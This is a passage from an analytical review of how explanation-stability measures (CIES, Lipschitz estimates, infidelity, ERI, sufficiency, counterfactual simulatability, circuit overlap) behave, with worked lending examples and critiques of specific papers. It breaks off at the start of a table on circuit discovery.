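The random forest and CatBoost have almost equal CIES scores but very different scores on both Lipschitz measures. Văduva and colleagues attribute this to boosted models having a few unimportant features with volatile SHAP values, which dominate the Lipschitz estimate but hardly affect CIES. If that were the main reason, giving all features equal weight should separate the two models, but their scores remain close, at 0.899 and 0.892.

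Scale is a more likely reason. Unlike the Lipschitz estimate, CIES divides by the size of the explanation. A Lipschitz score of 0.839 corresponds to a ratio of attribution change to input change of about 0.19, and a score of 0.307 to a ratio of about 2.3, so CatBoost's attributions moved roughly twelve times as far for the same change in the input. If they were also about twelve times as large, the relative change would be the same, and so would CIES. This could easily happen if the software computed attributions for probabilities in the forest and for log-odds in the boosted models, because log-odds change at least four times as fast as probabilities. Recomputing the Lipschitz scores on normalised attributions would show whether scale is the reason.

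### What users experience

Văduva and colleagues accept that CIES measures a joint property of the model and the explainer, and argue that this hardly matters in business. A manager who gets inconsistent explanations will distrust the system, whether the model or the explainer is at fault. They therefore propose CIES as a warning system.

The argument works well for low scores. If two similar applicants get incompatible letters, the lender has a problem whatever the cause, and a joint score will detect it. The explainer can change the score a lot. For the same LightGBM model on the original employee data, CIES was 0.936 with SHAP and 0.524 with LIME, and a company that uses LIME needs to know the second figure.

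But whoever then has to fix the problem needs to know its cause to decide whether to retrain the model or replace the explainer. The argument also doesn't help interpret high consistency scores. Customers of the lender that uses only postcodes would experience perfect consistency, so a warning system that measures consistency would never go off. An auditor who wants to know how the model reasons needs a test that accounts for the model's smoothness.

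### Smoothness as a virtue

A more ambitious defence is that smoothness is worth having for its own sake, so a score that favours smooth models favours better ones. Much of the evidence concerns 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than the change in the input. If such a network classifies by the sign of its output and outputs 0.5 for an image, no change to the image smaller than 0.5 can reverse the classification. Ordinary networks have no such guarantee, and changes too small for a person to see can often make them misclassify an image.

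Fel came to these networks after finding that attributions did little to help real users understand models in complex situations. One possible reason was that the models didn't reason in a way people could follow, in which case a better explainer would not help. Restricting the model to 1-Lipschitz functions was one attempt to make its reasoning easier to follow.

*How Good is your Explanation?* compared 1-Lipschitz networks with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, at similar accuracies of around 78%. It compared explanations of the same image from retrained models, so its results are not about similar inputs. Relative consistency is high if two models' explanations are close when both classify the image correctly and further apart when only one does. Moving from ordinary to 1-Lipschitz networks raised it from 0.15 to 0.81 for plain gradients, from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad and from 0.52 to 0.84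 for RISE, but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.24 for Grad-CAM++, which makes heat maps from a late layer of the network.

Smoothness alone doesn't mathematically imply these results, because two smooth models could give steady explanations and still rely on different parts of the same image. Scale can't explain the improvement either, because the comparison used rank correlations, which ignore scale. The constraint seems to have made separately trained networks more likely to rely on the same evidence, at least on this data set.

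In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) measured the difference between explanations of similar inputs as one minus their rank correlation, so lower values mean more similar explanations. For plain gradient maps on ImageNet, the value was 0.60 for a 1-Lipschitz network and 0.74 for an ordinary one. On pictures of clothing, the values were 0.59 and 0.91. The 1-Lipschitz networks had lower values in all twelve comparisons, across three explainers and four data sets. But a value of 0.60 means a rank correlation of only 0.40, so the explanations still changed considerably.

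The 1-Lipschitz networks' explanations were also mostly more faithful. One test measures whether replacing the pixels with the highest attributions lowers the network's score most. When the pixels were replaced with random noise, gradient maps on ImageNet scored 0.240 on this test for the 1-Lipschitz network and 0.004 for the ordinary one. There were a few exceptions, including Grad-CAM on ImageNet. The 1-Lipschitz gradient maps also matched the parts of images that people consider important better than the maps from more than 100 other networks did, but agreement with people is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

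This result can't be credited to smoothness alone. Serrurier and colleagues trained their networks with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. They prove that, for an ideal solution with separate classes, the gradient points towards the nearest input on the boundary between the classes, and the size of the output gives the distance to it. A gradient map therefore shows what would have to change in the input for the decision to change. The ordinary networks had a different loss and different activation functions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constraint. *How Good is your Explanation?* did not use networks trained with this loss, which makes it somewhat better evidence for the effect of the constraint itself.

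On ImageNet, the 1-Lipschitz network reached 67% accuracy, compared with 75% for the ordinary one, and doubling its number of parameters raised this only to 70%. It also took three to six times as long to train. The constraint limits how fast the output changes, but not how fast the gradient does. Halving the third example gives 0.5*x* + 0.0005 sin(1000*x*), which is 1-Lipschitz, but its gradient still swings between 0 and 1.

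The experiments provide reasonable support for using smoother image models, especially where small disturbances should not affect the decision, but they don't show that low explanation variance is evidence of good reasoning. The postcode model refuses people because of where they live, yet it satisfies the constraint, since its score never changes by more than 0.3 times the change in the input.

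## Can an explanation be stable and still report what the model does?

The postcode model has steady explanations because its score is a straight line, but an explainer can also be steady because it ignores the model. Suppose the lender's software never queries the model and prints the same attribution, (0.6, 0.4) for debt and credit history, in every refusal letter. This constant explainer has zero explanation variance, max-sensitivity and local Lipschitz estimate for every model and every set of neighbours, so no other explainer can score better on these measures. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation minimises max-sensitivity, their own measure, even if the constant is nonsense.

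A constant explanation can be correct. The model 2*a* + *b* has the gradient (2, 1) for every applicant, so a constant explainer that returns (2, 1) describes it correctly. But one that returns (1, 2) gets the same perfect consistency score. To tell them apart, we need a measure that compares the explanation with the model.

### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues propose a measure called infidelity. It treats the explanation as a prediction of how the model will respond to a change in the input, and takes the mean squared error of that prediction:

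Infidelity = E[(*I*·φ(*x*) − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²].

Here *I* is a random change to the input, and whoever runs the test chooses its distribution. Suppose an explanation gives debt a rate of −0.4, and *I* removes 0.2 of debt. The explanation predicts that the score will rise by 0.08. If the score rises by 0.05, the squared error is 0.03² = 0.0009. On the model 2*a* + *b*, the constant explainer (2, 1) has zero infidelity, but (1, 2) does not.

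The choice of *I* determines which explainer has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient minimises infidelity when *I* is a tiny change to a single feature. For one way of removing random sets of features, SHAP values minimise it once they are converted from contributions to rates. Two explainers can therefore disagree even when each is as faithful as possible, because they predict the effects of different changes.

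Low infidelity also limits how unsteady an explanation can be. Yeh and colleagues show that if an explanation varies much more than the model's output around some input, its infidelity must be high at some point nearby. For the model *x* + 0.001 sin(1000*x*), for example, the gradient is accurate for tiny changes in *x* but not for larger ones. Where the slope is 2, the gradient predicts that lowering *x* by 0.1 will lower the output by 0.2, but the output falls by only about 0.1.

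### Averaging over a neighbourhood

Averaging the gradient over nearby points would fix that error, since the average slope is 1. Yeh and colleagues study this smoothing for any explainer. The smoothed explanation of *x* is a weighted average of its neighbours' explanations. When the explanations are gradients and the weights are Gaussian, this method is SmoothGrad.

They prove that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation is at most the weighted average of the neighbours' max-sensitivities. Their result for infidelity has the form

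Infidelity(smoothed, at *x*) ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × the neighbours' average infidelity.

C₁ is small if the model's response to *I* differs little between *x* and its neighbours, relative to the size of the explanations' errors. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if the neighbours' explanations have opposite errors that cancel when averaged. With C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.5, the factor is 0.625, so smoothing must reduce infidelity below the neighbours' average. With C₁ = 0.16 and the same C₂, the factor is 2.5, and the theorem does not rule out an increase.

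The theorem as printed allows C₁ up to 1/√2, or about 0.71. This cannot be right, because the denominator is negative once C₁ exceeds 1/4, and a mean squared error cannot be negative. The guarantee that smoothing does no harm requires an even stricter condition, C₂ ≤ 1 − 2√C₁. That guarantee compares the smoothed explanation of *x* with the average over its neighbours, so smoothing can still make the explanation of *x* worse if the original was unusually good.

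In experiments on images, smoothing usually helped. For plain gradients on MNIST, it lowered max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, it lowered infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 but left max-sensitivity at 1.15. However, the most faithful explanation can also be the least stable. On ImageNet, the explainer with the lowest infidelity (0.04) had the highest max-sensitivity (1.33). Its low infidelity was expected, because Yeh and colleagues designed it to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed, and they tested it with the same change.

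They also tested whether people could use the explanations. They made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people then saw explanations and guessed which half the model used. With plain gradients, infidelity was 0.55 and 47% of the guesses were right. Smoothing lowered infidelity to 0.38, but only 50% of the guesses were right, the same as chance. With an explanation that minimised infidelity for removing either half of the image, 88% were right. This explanation had the advantage of being optimised for exactly the change that separated the two models, whereas smoothing only made the gradients a little better at predicting the effect of that change.

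### Stability from a wider window

Smoothing can make an explanation as stable as anyone wants. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features, in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. C-LIME fits a plain linear model to the outputs at random points around the input, without LIME's bins, distance weights or complexity penalty. SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same explanation on average if they draw their points from the same Gaussian distribution.

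They then bound how fast this explanation can change. If the model's gradient is never longer than *M* and the window has standard deviation σ, the Lipschitz constant of the explanation is at most *M*/(2σ). Doubling σ halves the bound. The bound depends on the model only through *M*, so a wide enough window will make the explanations of any such model look steady, regardless of how many rules the model applies.

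The bound applies to the average over infinitely many samples. Agarwal and colleagues found that, with few samples, smaller windows made both methods converge faster and become robust sooner. A wide window can therefore make explanations vary less between inputs but still vary a lot between reruns on the same input.

### One rule, two explanations

Suppose a lender scores each applicant by the larger of income and collateral, both measured from 0 to 1:

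*f* = max(income, collateral).

The rule is the same for every applicant and the score is continuous, but the gradient is (1, 0) for an applicant with more income than collateral and (0, 1) for one with more collateral than income. If half of an applicant's neighbours have more income and half have more collateral, the average gradient is (0.5, 0.5). Each neighbour's squared distance from that average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the explanation variance is 0.5.

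The model that switched from debt to credit history at an income of $41,100 had the same variance. A lender who looked only at the score could not tell a model that always takes the larger of two numbers from one that changes its criteria at an arbitrary income.

These differences between gradients are useful. For an applicant with an income of 0.6 and collateral of 0.5, a little more income raises the score and a little more collateral does nothing. For an applicant with the two numbers swapped, the effects are swapped too. An explainer that gave both applicants the same rates would be more stable, but it would mislead at least one of them.

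SHAP is much steadier here. With hidden features set to zero, the first applicant's values are 0.35 for income and 0.25 for collateral, and the second applicant's are the reverse. If the neighbours are evenly split between these two, the variance is 0.005. The first applicant's 0.25 for collateral is correct, because collateral would have supported the score if income had been hidden. But it does not mean that the applicant would gain from slightly more collateral.

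SmoothGrad falls between the two, depending on its window width σ. With σ = 0.1, the first applicant's explanation is about (0.76, 0.24), and with σ = 1 it is about (0.53, 0.47). As the window grows, every applicant's explanation approaches (0.5, 0.5), so SmoothGrad approaches a constant explainer.

Smoothing makes the explanation more faithful for changes large enough that they may cross the tie, and less faithful for changes too small to reach it. Let the change *I* be Gaussian with variance *s*² in each feature. For an applicant almost exactly at the tie, the gradient (1, 0) has an infidelity of *s*², while (0.5, 0.5) has *s*²/2, the lowest possible. For the applicant with 0.6 and 0.5, changes much smaller than 0.1 never reach the tie, so the plain gradient has almost no infidelity, while the smoothed (0.76, 0.24) has about 0.12*s*².

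The example also shows that the bound by Agarwal and colleagues is slightly too small. With *M* = 1, their bound limits the change in the smoothed gradient to 0.5/σ per unit of change in the input, but near the tie the smoothed gradient changes by about 0.56/σ. Doubling their constant to *M*/σ makes the bound always hold, and the point about wider windows still stands.

### Explanations that tell people what to change

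An applicant who was refused may mainly want to know how to get approved, which researchers call recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that providing recourse can be incompatible with stability. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can get a good enough result by changing their features by at most some distance δ, the attribution points in the direction of such a change. The length of the attribution vector does not matter. If several directions work, the attribution can point in any of them, and if none works, it can be anything.

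They also require very little stability, only that the attribution be continuous, meaning it changes by less and less as two inputs get closer. Even so, they prove that for any δ and almost any way of defining a good result from the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can meet both requirements.

A continuous attribution can fail to show which way to change an input. Suppose someone wants to raise the function *x*² by at least 0.5 and can move *x* by at most 1. Moving left works if *x* is at most 0.25, and moving right works if *x* is at least −0.25. The attribution therefore has to be negative below −0.25, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.25, where only moving right works. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would work.

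Fokkema and colleagues also give a practical example, based on one author's attempts to get a Dutch railway card. A program accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The easiest fix for a rejected picture is to lighten the person relative to the background if they are already slightly lighter, and to darken them if they are slightly darker. Two pictures that look the same may therefore need opposite advice. When they tested a picture near the point of equal brightness, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all gave flat maps, which would not help anyone get the picture accepted.

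The same conflict arises for the lender that uses the larger of income and collateral. Suppose approval requires a score of 0.6, and applicants can change their features by a total distance of at most 0.1. An applicant with an income of 0.51 and collateral of 0.49 can succeed only by raising income. If income is 0.49 and collateral is 0.51, only raising collateral works. If both are 0.50, raising either one alone works, but splitting the effort between them does not. The explanation therefore has to switch abruptly somewhere, whichever method produces it. An applicant with 0.55 for both is close enough to approval that raising both would work.

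The theorem does not apply to every model. Fokkema and colleagues prove that an explanation can satisfy both requirements if the approved inputs form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two approved inputs is also approved. A model that applies a cutoff to a linear score meets this condition. The larger-of-two model does not, because it approves (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) but refuses their average, (0.3, 0.3).

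The exceptions in the approval setting are the points equally close to two different approved inputs. Everyone near such a point has a close neighbour who needs different advice, even though these points have zero volume and a random applicant will almost never land exactly on one. Fokkema and colleagues do not estimate how many people this affects in real data.

Where the two aims conflict, they give priority to recourse, which seems right for a refusal letter. They also suggest returning a set of options instead of a single vector. The applicant at 0.50 and 0.50 would learn that either income or collateral could be raised, and would share one option with each neighbour. The measure would then have to use a distance between sets instead of a distance between two vectors.

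### When the model's output jumps

Sengupta and colleagues, who proposed the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), have an impossibility theorem of their own. It concerns discontinuous models, whose output can jump however little the input changes. They assume that the explainer is locally faithful, meaning that for some positive constant *c* and every *x*′ close enough to *x*,

distance between φ(*x*) and φ(*x*′) ≥ *c* × |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|.

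If the output jumps by 0.3 between two inputs, their explanations must differ by at least 0.3*c*, however close the inputs are, so the explainer is unstable there.

Sengupta and colleagues introduce the condition to exclude constant explainers, but it also excludes the correct gradient of a linear model. That gradient is the same everywhere while the model's output changes, so the left side is zero, the right side is not, and the condition fails for every positive *c*. Elsewhere, the same paper uses this gradient as its example of perfect stability.

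SHAP does meet the condition. SHAP values with a fixed baseline can be stable only if the model's output is stable, and with *d* features they satisfy the inequality for *c* = 1/√*d*. So the theorem is informative for SHAP, and Sengupta and colleagues' suggestion to smooth the model makes sense. The theorem does not cover gradients. A decision tree's output has jumps, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so the gradient is very stable and uninformative.

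### Whether the ERI rewards smoothness

Sengupta and colleagues concede that a constant explainer, the smoothest one possible, gets the maximum ERI score. In the same passage, however, they deny that the ERI merely rewards smooth explanations, writing that "smoothness is neither sufficient nor necessary for high ERI."

The denial is partly right, because the ERI has several versions, and an explainer that changes gently under noise may still score badly when someone duplicates a feature or retrains the model. But the version for small random noise does measure smoothness around the input. Like explanation variance, it depends on the explainer's Jacobian, and Sengupta and colleagues themselves say that the index penalises explanations that change sharply.

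They also measure how useful four explainers were by how well the top-ranked features predicted the outcome (R²). They report this alongside a version of the ERI that compares explanations at consecutive points in time.

| Explainer | ERI over time | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Mean attribution | 1.000 | 0.228 |
| Label only | 0.630 | 0.728 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.869 |

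Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The table supports "not sufficient", but the most useful explainer had by far the lowest ERI, which seems inconsistent with "necessary". Four explainers are too few to establish a general trade-off between reliability and usefulness. Still, inputs change over time, and if an explainer follows the model, we should expect its explanations to change with them.

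Their own explainer, MCIR, has exactly zero drift in every test they list, which a note attributes to its construction. They say it depends on the input and so differs in kind from a constant explainer. But its formula contains no individual input. It uses only mutual information, which measures how features and outputs vary together across the data. If the explanations did vary from input to input, noise should cause at least a little drift. They recommend combining the ERI with a separate check that the explanation is useful, and MCIR's results are a good reason to do so.

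### Starting from the explanation

All these measures start with similar inputs and compare their explanations. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) instead starts with inputs that share an explanation and compares their predictions. It defines "consistency" as the probability that an input with the same explanation as *x* also gets the same prediction. For example, two applicants who receive the same letter should have received the same decision.

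A constant explainer does badly on this test. If the lender refuses 70% of applicants and gives everyone the same explanation, consistency is 0.7 for those it refused and 0.3 for those it approved. But an explainer that returns the entire application passes, because two people get the same explanation only if their applications are identical, and then the model gives them the same decision. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that this trivial explainer is always consistent.

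Returning the whole application as the explanation would score 1 by the definition of consistency but 0 by the usual estimate, unless the data contain duplicates. *DISCRET* (2024), a paper on explaining treatment effects, gives the formula for the estimate. If ten applicants share an explanation and eight of them were refused, the estimate for a refused applicant is (8 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78, since the applicant does not count as their own match. If nobody else shares the explanation, the estimate is zero. Dasgupta and colleagues note that faithfulness can be impossible to verify when there are too many different explanations. Attribution vectors have this problem too, because their decimals rarely match exactly. The estimate works better for short rules, or for letters that name a single main reason.

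Weinbauer and colleagues describe another way an explainer can pass the tests without explaining anything. Suppose every review contains a comma and a full stop, and an explainer highlights the comma in positive reviews and the full stop in negative ones. Reviews with the same explanation then always have the same label. A lender could do something similar by naming debt in every refusal letter and income in every approval. Consistency in Dasgupta's sense would be perfect, and explanation variance would be zero among neighbours with the same decision. Even together, the two tests cannot detect that the letters only repeat the decision.

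A correct gradient can still fail this criterion. A linear model has the same gradient for applicants it approves and applicants it refuses, so its gradient has the same consistency as a constant explainer. SHAP passes because its values add up to the output minus a fixed baseline, so inputs with identical SHAP vectors have the same output. Local faithfulness separates gradients from SHAP in the same way, because both criteria require the explanation to carry information about the *output*, and a gradient describes how the output would change.

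Dasgupta and colleagues also propose a stricter measure, sufficiency, which counts every input the explanation applies to, including those that received a different explanation. Highlighting "great" in a positive review fails if a negative review says "not great". Even quoting the whole text can fail, since one text may be part of another. Weinbauer and colleagues found that 21% of the texts in SST-2 appear inside a text with a different label, partly because the dataset includes phrases cut from longer sentences. Loan applications all have the same fields, so none is part of another, and returning the whole application again gets a perfect score but is useless as an explanation.

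### Should an explanation be steadier than its model?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leaned towards yes, except when an engineer is debugging the model. The function *x* + 0.001 sin(1000*x*) supports their view, because reporting its slope as 1 is more useful than reporting a slope that swings between 0 and 2, unless someone cares about changes in *x* of less than about 0.001. Yeh and colleagues add evidence that moderate smoothing can make explanations of real networks both steadier and more faithful.

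Yeh and colleagues themselves raise the objection that making an explanation more stable may remove information. The explanation may vary because the model does, or because it measures the model's slope, which can vary more than the model's output. The two gradient maps of the bull mastiff picture looked very different, but each described the network's slope accurately, and someone studying how to attack the network would need that information. An explanation that is more stable than the model may also point refused applicants to a change that does not help them.

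Both sides can be right, because they are considering different changes to the input. The lender could settle this for its own letters by deciding how large a change each explanation should cover, such as 2,000 dollars of income, and measuring infidelity for changes of that size. If smoothing lowers both variance and infidelity, the variation it removed was probably irrelevant to the applicants. If smoothing lowers variance but raises infidelity, it has made the letters more consistent by making them less accurate.

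## Does the measure work for language models' written explanations and internal circuits?

Suppose the lender replaces its model and its explanation software with a language model that reads each application, makes the decision and writes the refusal letter. The letters contain no attributions to subtract from one another, so someone has to decide what counts as a difference between two letters before computing their variance.

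### Distance between two texts

The simplest way to compare explanations is by their wording. The Jaccard index is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. "Your debt is too high" and "Your debt is not too high" share five words out of six, so their similarity is 0.83. "Your debt is too high" and "You owe too much" share one word out of eight, which gives 0.125. Sentences that contradict each other can therefore score much higher than sentences that mean the same thing.

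A sentence encoder can do better. It turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, and gives texts with related meanings similar vectors. Cosine similarity and explanation variance then work as they do for attributions, although the average vector may not correspond to any sentence. Embeddings usually handle synonyms well, but a sentence and its negation can still have similar embeddings because they are about the same thing.

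An entailment test can distinguish a statement from its denial. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so two letters that entail each other have the same meaning. If we group the letters by meaning and *pₖ* is the share of letters in group *k*, two letters drawn independently differ in meaning with probability 1 − Σ*pₖ*². If a difference in meaning counts as a distance of 1, the explanation variance is half that probability, so we don't need an average letter to calculate it. For example, if three of four letters cite debt and one cites credit history, the variance is 0.1875. But entailment can hold in only one direction. "You missed two payments" entails "You missed payments", but not the other way round, so the evaluator has to decide whether such a pair counts as consistent.

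One can also compare the predictions a reader would draw from each letter, such as whether a smaller debt would have led to approval. Two letters are then equivalent if they lead to the same predictions, even if their wording differs. Unlike the other distances, this one can be checked against the model by submitting the changed application and seeing whether the model approves it.

### A generic reason

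An applicant who missed two payments in March asks three times, in different words, why the lender refused the loan. One language model always replies, "Your application did not meet our lending criteria." Another replies, "You missed two payments in March," then "Two payments went unpaid in March," then "You missed payments in March."

| | Generic model | Specific model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard similarity of the replies | 1 | 0.57 |
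| Pairs of replies that entail each other | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Reply suggests that paying on time would have helped | No | Yes |

The generic model gets a perfect score for consistency, while the specific model loses points for changing its wording and for once leaving out the number of payments. The generic reply is a written version of the constant explainer, but it is harder to detect because it is true of every applicant the lender refuses, whereas a fixed attribution of (0.6, 0.4) is usually wrong for some applicants.

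The specific replies may still give the wrong reason for the refusal. The model may have refused the loan because of debt, and none of the comparisons between replies would reveal this.

### Selected words as explanations

Rationale models, an older kind of language-processing model, extract their explanations from the input text. A selector network picks out some of the words, called the rationale, and a classifier network sees only those words.

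Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, trained two rationale models to grade the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. They then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a word that fitted the gap and shared a WordNet entry with the original. People who checked 100 edited sentences judged that 91 had kept their sentiment and that the same rationale was still adequate for all 91.

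Edits that did not change the prediction still changed one model's rationale 33.5% of the time and the other's 22.6% of the time, or around 30% overall. Most of these changes involved a single word, but in the less stable model, over 70% of the changes affected a word other than the one replaced. Graduate students who tried to match rationales to the original and edited sentences got 45 of 80 pairs right, which is close to chance.

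These changes altered what the classifier received, so they weren't caused by an explainer misreporting the model. But stability would not have shown that the rationales were good explanations. A selector can signal its decision through which words it selects, like the explainer that highlights a comma in positive reviews and a full stop in negative ones. In an example by Zheng and colleagues, the selector picks the first word of a positive text or the first two words of a negative one. Edits that preserve the prediction would never change these positions, so the rationales would be perfectly stable.

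### Predicting answers from explanations

If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a test called counterfactual simulatability. Language models wrote follow-up questions for each explanation, and readers judged which answer, if any, the explanation entailed. Precision is the share of questions with an entailed answer on which the model gave that answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so it is higher for explanations that cover more varied cases.

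On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. On a task of choosing the better of two replies, with GPT-4 used in place of human readers, it was about 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4. Whether the models wrote the explanation before or after the answer made little difference. Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise. The correlation between precision and plausibility ratings was 0.012, while different people's ratings had a correlation of 0.388 with one another.

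The lender's generic reply would have undefined precision on this test rather than a perfect score, because it entails no answer to questions such as "Would you have approved me if I had paid on time?" and so leaves nothing to average. A reply that answers only one easy question could still reach 100%, so precision needs to be considered alongside generality. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two.

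### Training a model to match its explanations

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, tried to raise precision by training. They had GPT-4 write follow-up questions to existing question-explanation pairs, and had Claude 2 answer them in line with the original explanation. They then finetuned LLaMA-2-13B on these examples. They call their measure "consistency", but it is precision as defined above, so a high value does not mean that the explanations vary little.

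For related questions, average precision rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four data sets used for training and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. For reworded versions of the same questions, it rose from 73.7% to 77.1% on those seven. In the paper's own results, precision fell in one case, from 73.9% to 72.3% on reworded questions from BoolQ, although the paper reports an improvement on every data set and for both kinds of question. The drop is small enough to be noise.

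Training can make a model match its explanations by improving the explanations, which it sometimes did by making them less sweeping, or by changing the model's answers. When asked whether the film *Age of Ultron* came after *Winter Soldier*, the model gave essentially the same explanation before and after training, but precision on the follow-up questions rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model answered them differently. That change may be desirable, but the explanation did not become a better description of the original model. Training could even teach a model to be consistently wrong. In the paper's own illustration of the method, the answer to the follow-up question is that penguins can fly, because all birds can.

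### The gain from reading an explanation

High precision can also come from questions that are easy to predict. If a model refuses nearly every applicant, a reader can predict most of its decisions without reading any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured how much the explanation adds:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

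If readers predict 80% of the decisions without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. A useless explanation scores 0, and one that makes predictions worse scores below 0.

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven data sets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. One question might describe a patient and ask whether he has heart disease. The model answered and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The second patient came from the same data set and usually differed from the first in at most two features. The study used 7,000 such pairs.

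Explanations helped for all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain was between 11.0% and 36.5%. By topic, the average normalised gain ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made a similar before-and-after comparison with human readers as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

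Some of the gain may have little to do with the model's own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The drop supports their view that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained, so another model could supply most of what helped the readers, such as which symptoms usually matter.

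For about 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. In one, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

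A model that answers the same question differently on different runs is also hard to predict, however honest its explanations are. To measure this effect, Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from two models and calculated the gain of an ideal reader who always predicts the most common one. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal gain was 77.8% and the measured gain was 35.6%. For gemma-3-27B-it, they were 91.0% and 34.9%. Random variation in the answers therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen3-32B and a seventh for gemma-3-27B-it. Mayne and colleagues conclude that this variation doesn't cause most of the unfaithfulness.

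### Why prediction is a different test

Like infidelity, a prediction test compares explanations with the model's behavior rather than with each other. If the lender's model switches from debt to credit history at an income of $41,100, letters that give the right reason on each side of that threshold will vary. They still help readers predict what would happen to an applicant whose income stays on the same side. If every letter stated the whole rule, including the threshold, the letters would have zero variance and allow the best predictions.

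An explanation can predict a language model's decisions correctly without describing the computation that produced them. The model might predict its own lending decisions correctly because it infers from general knowledge that lenders dislike missed payments. Finding out whether the model uses the same computation for similar inputs requires looking inside it.

### Circuits and how researchers find them

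A circuit is the set of internal components that researchers credit with a behaviour. In a language model, these may be attention heads (which move information between words), MLP blocks (which process the information at each word), or the connections between them (edges).

One common test behaviour is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers run the model on this sentence and on a corrupted version with a different answer. They replace one component's activation in the first run with its value from the second and record how much the output changes. Repeating this for every component is slow, so in most studies they estimate the effects from gradients. They average each component's effect over many prompts and keep the components with the highest averages. They often compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, computed on components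 or edges instead of words.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit found by a search as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks, then repeated the search with different prompts. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different output from the full model.

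| What changed | Mean overlap of circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same data set | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New data sets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Redrawing the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewriting them did, which seems odd, but the rows are not quite comparable because one of the three tasks had no paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn data sets. That is a strict standard for small circuits. Some of theirs had only six edges, and two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

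The choice of method mattered even more than the prompts. For one task, changing how scores are combined and how activations are replaced lowered the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086.

### What averaging over prompts can hide

Méloux and colleagues also measured the exact effects of individual edges in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so an edge's effect depended heavily on the prompt. For such an edge, an average over 100 independent prompts would have a standard error of only 5% of the mean. A circuit built from averages can therefore be stable even if the computation varies from prompt to prompt.

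Suppose a model uses component A for half its prompts and component B for the other half. In every sample of 1,000 prompts, A and B each matter for about half the prompts, so both are included in the circuit. The circuits from different samples are identical, with an overlap of 1, but no prompt uses both components.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately created this situation by mixing equal numbers of prompts from two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They then looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Faithfulness here measures how much of the full model's performance the circuit reproduces. A value of 1 means all of it, and a negative value means the circuit does worse than having no circuit.

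| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
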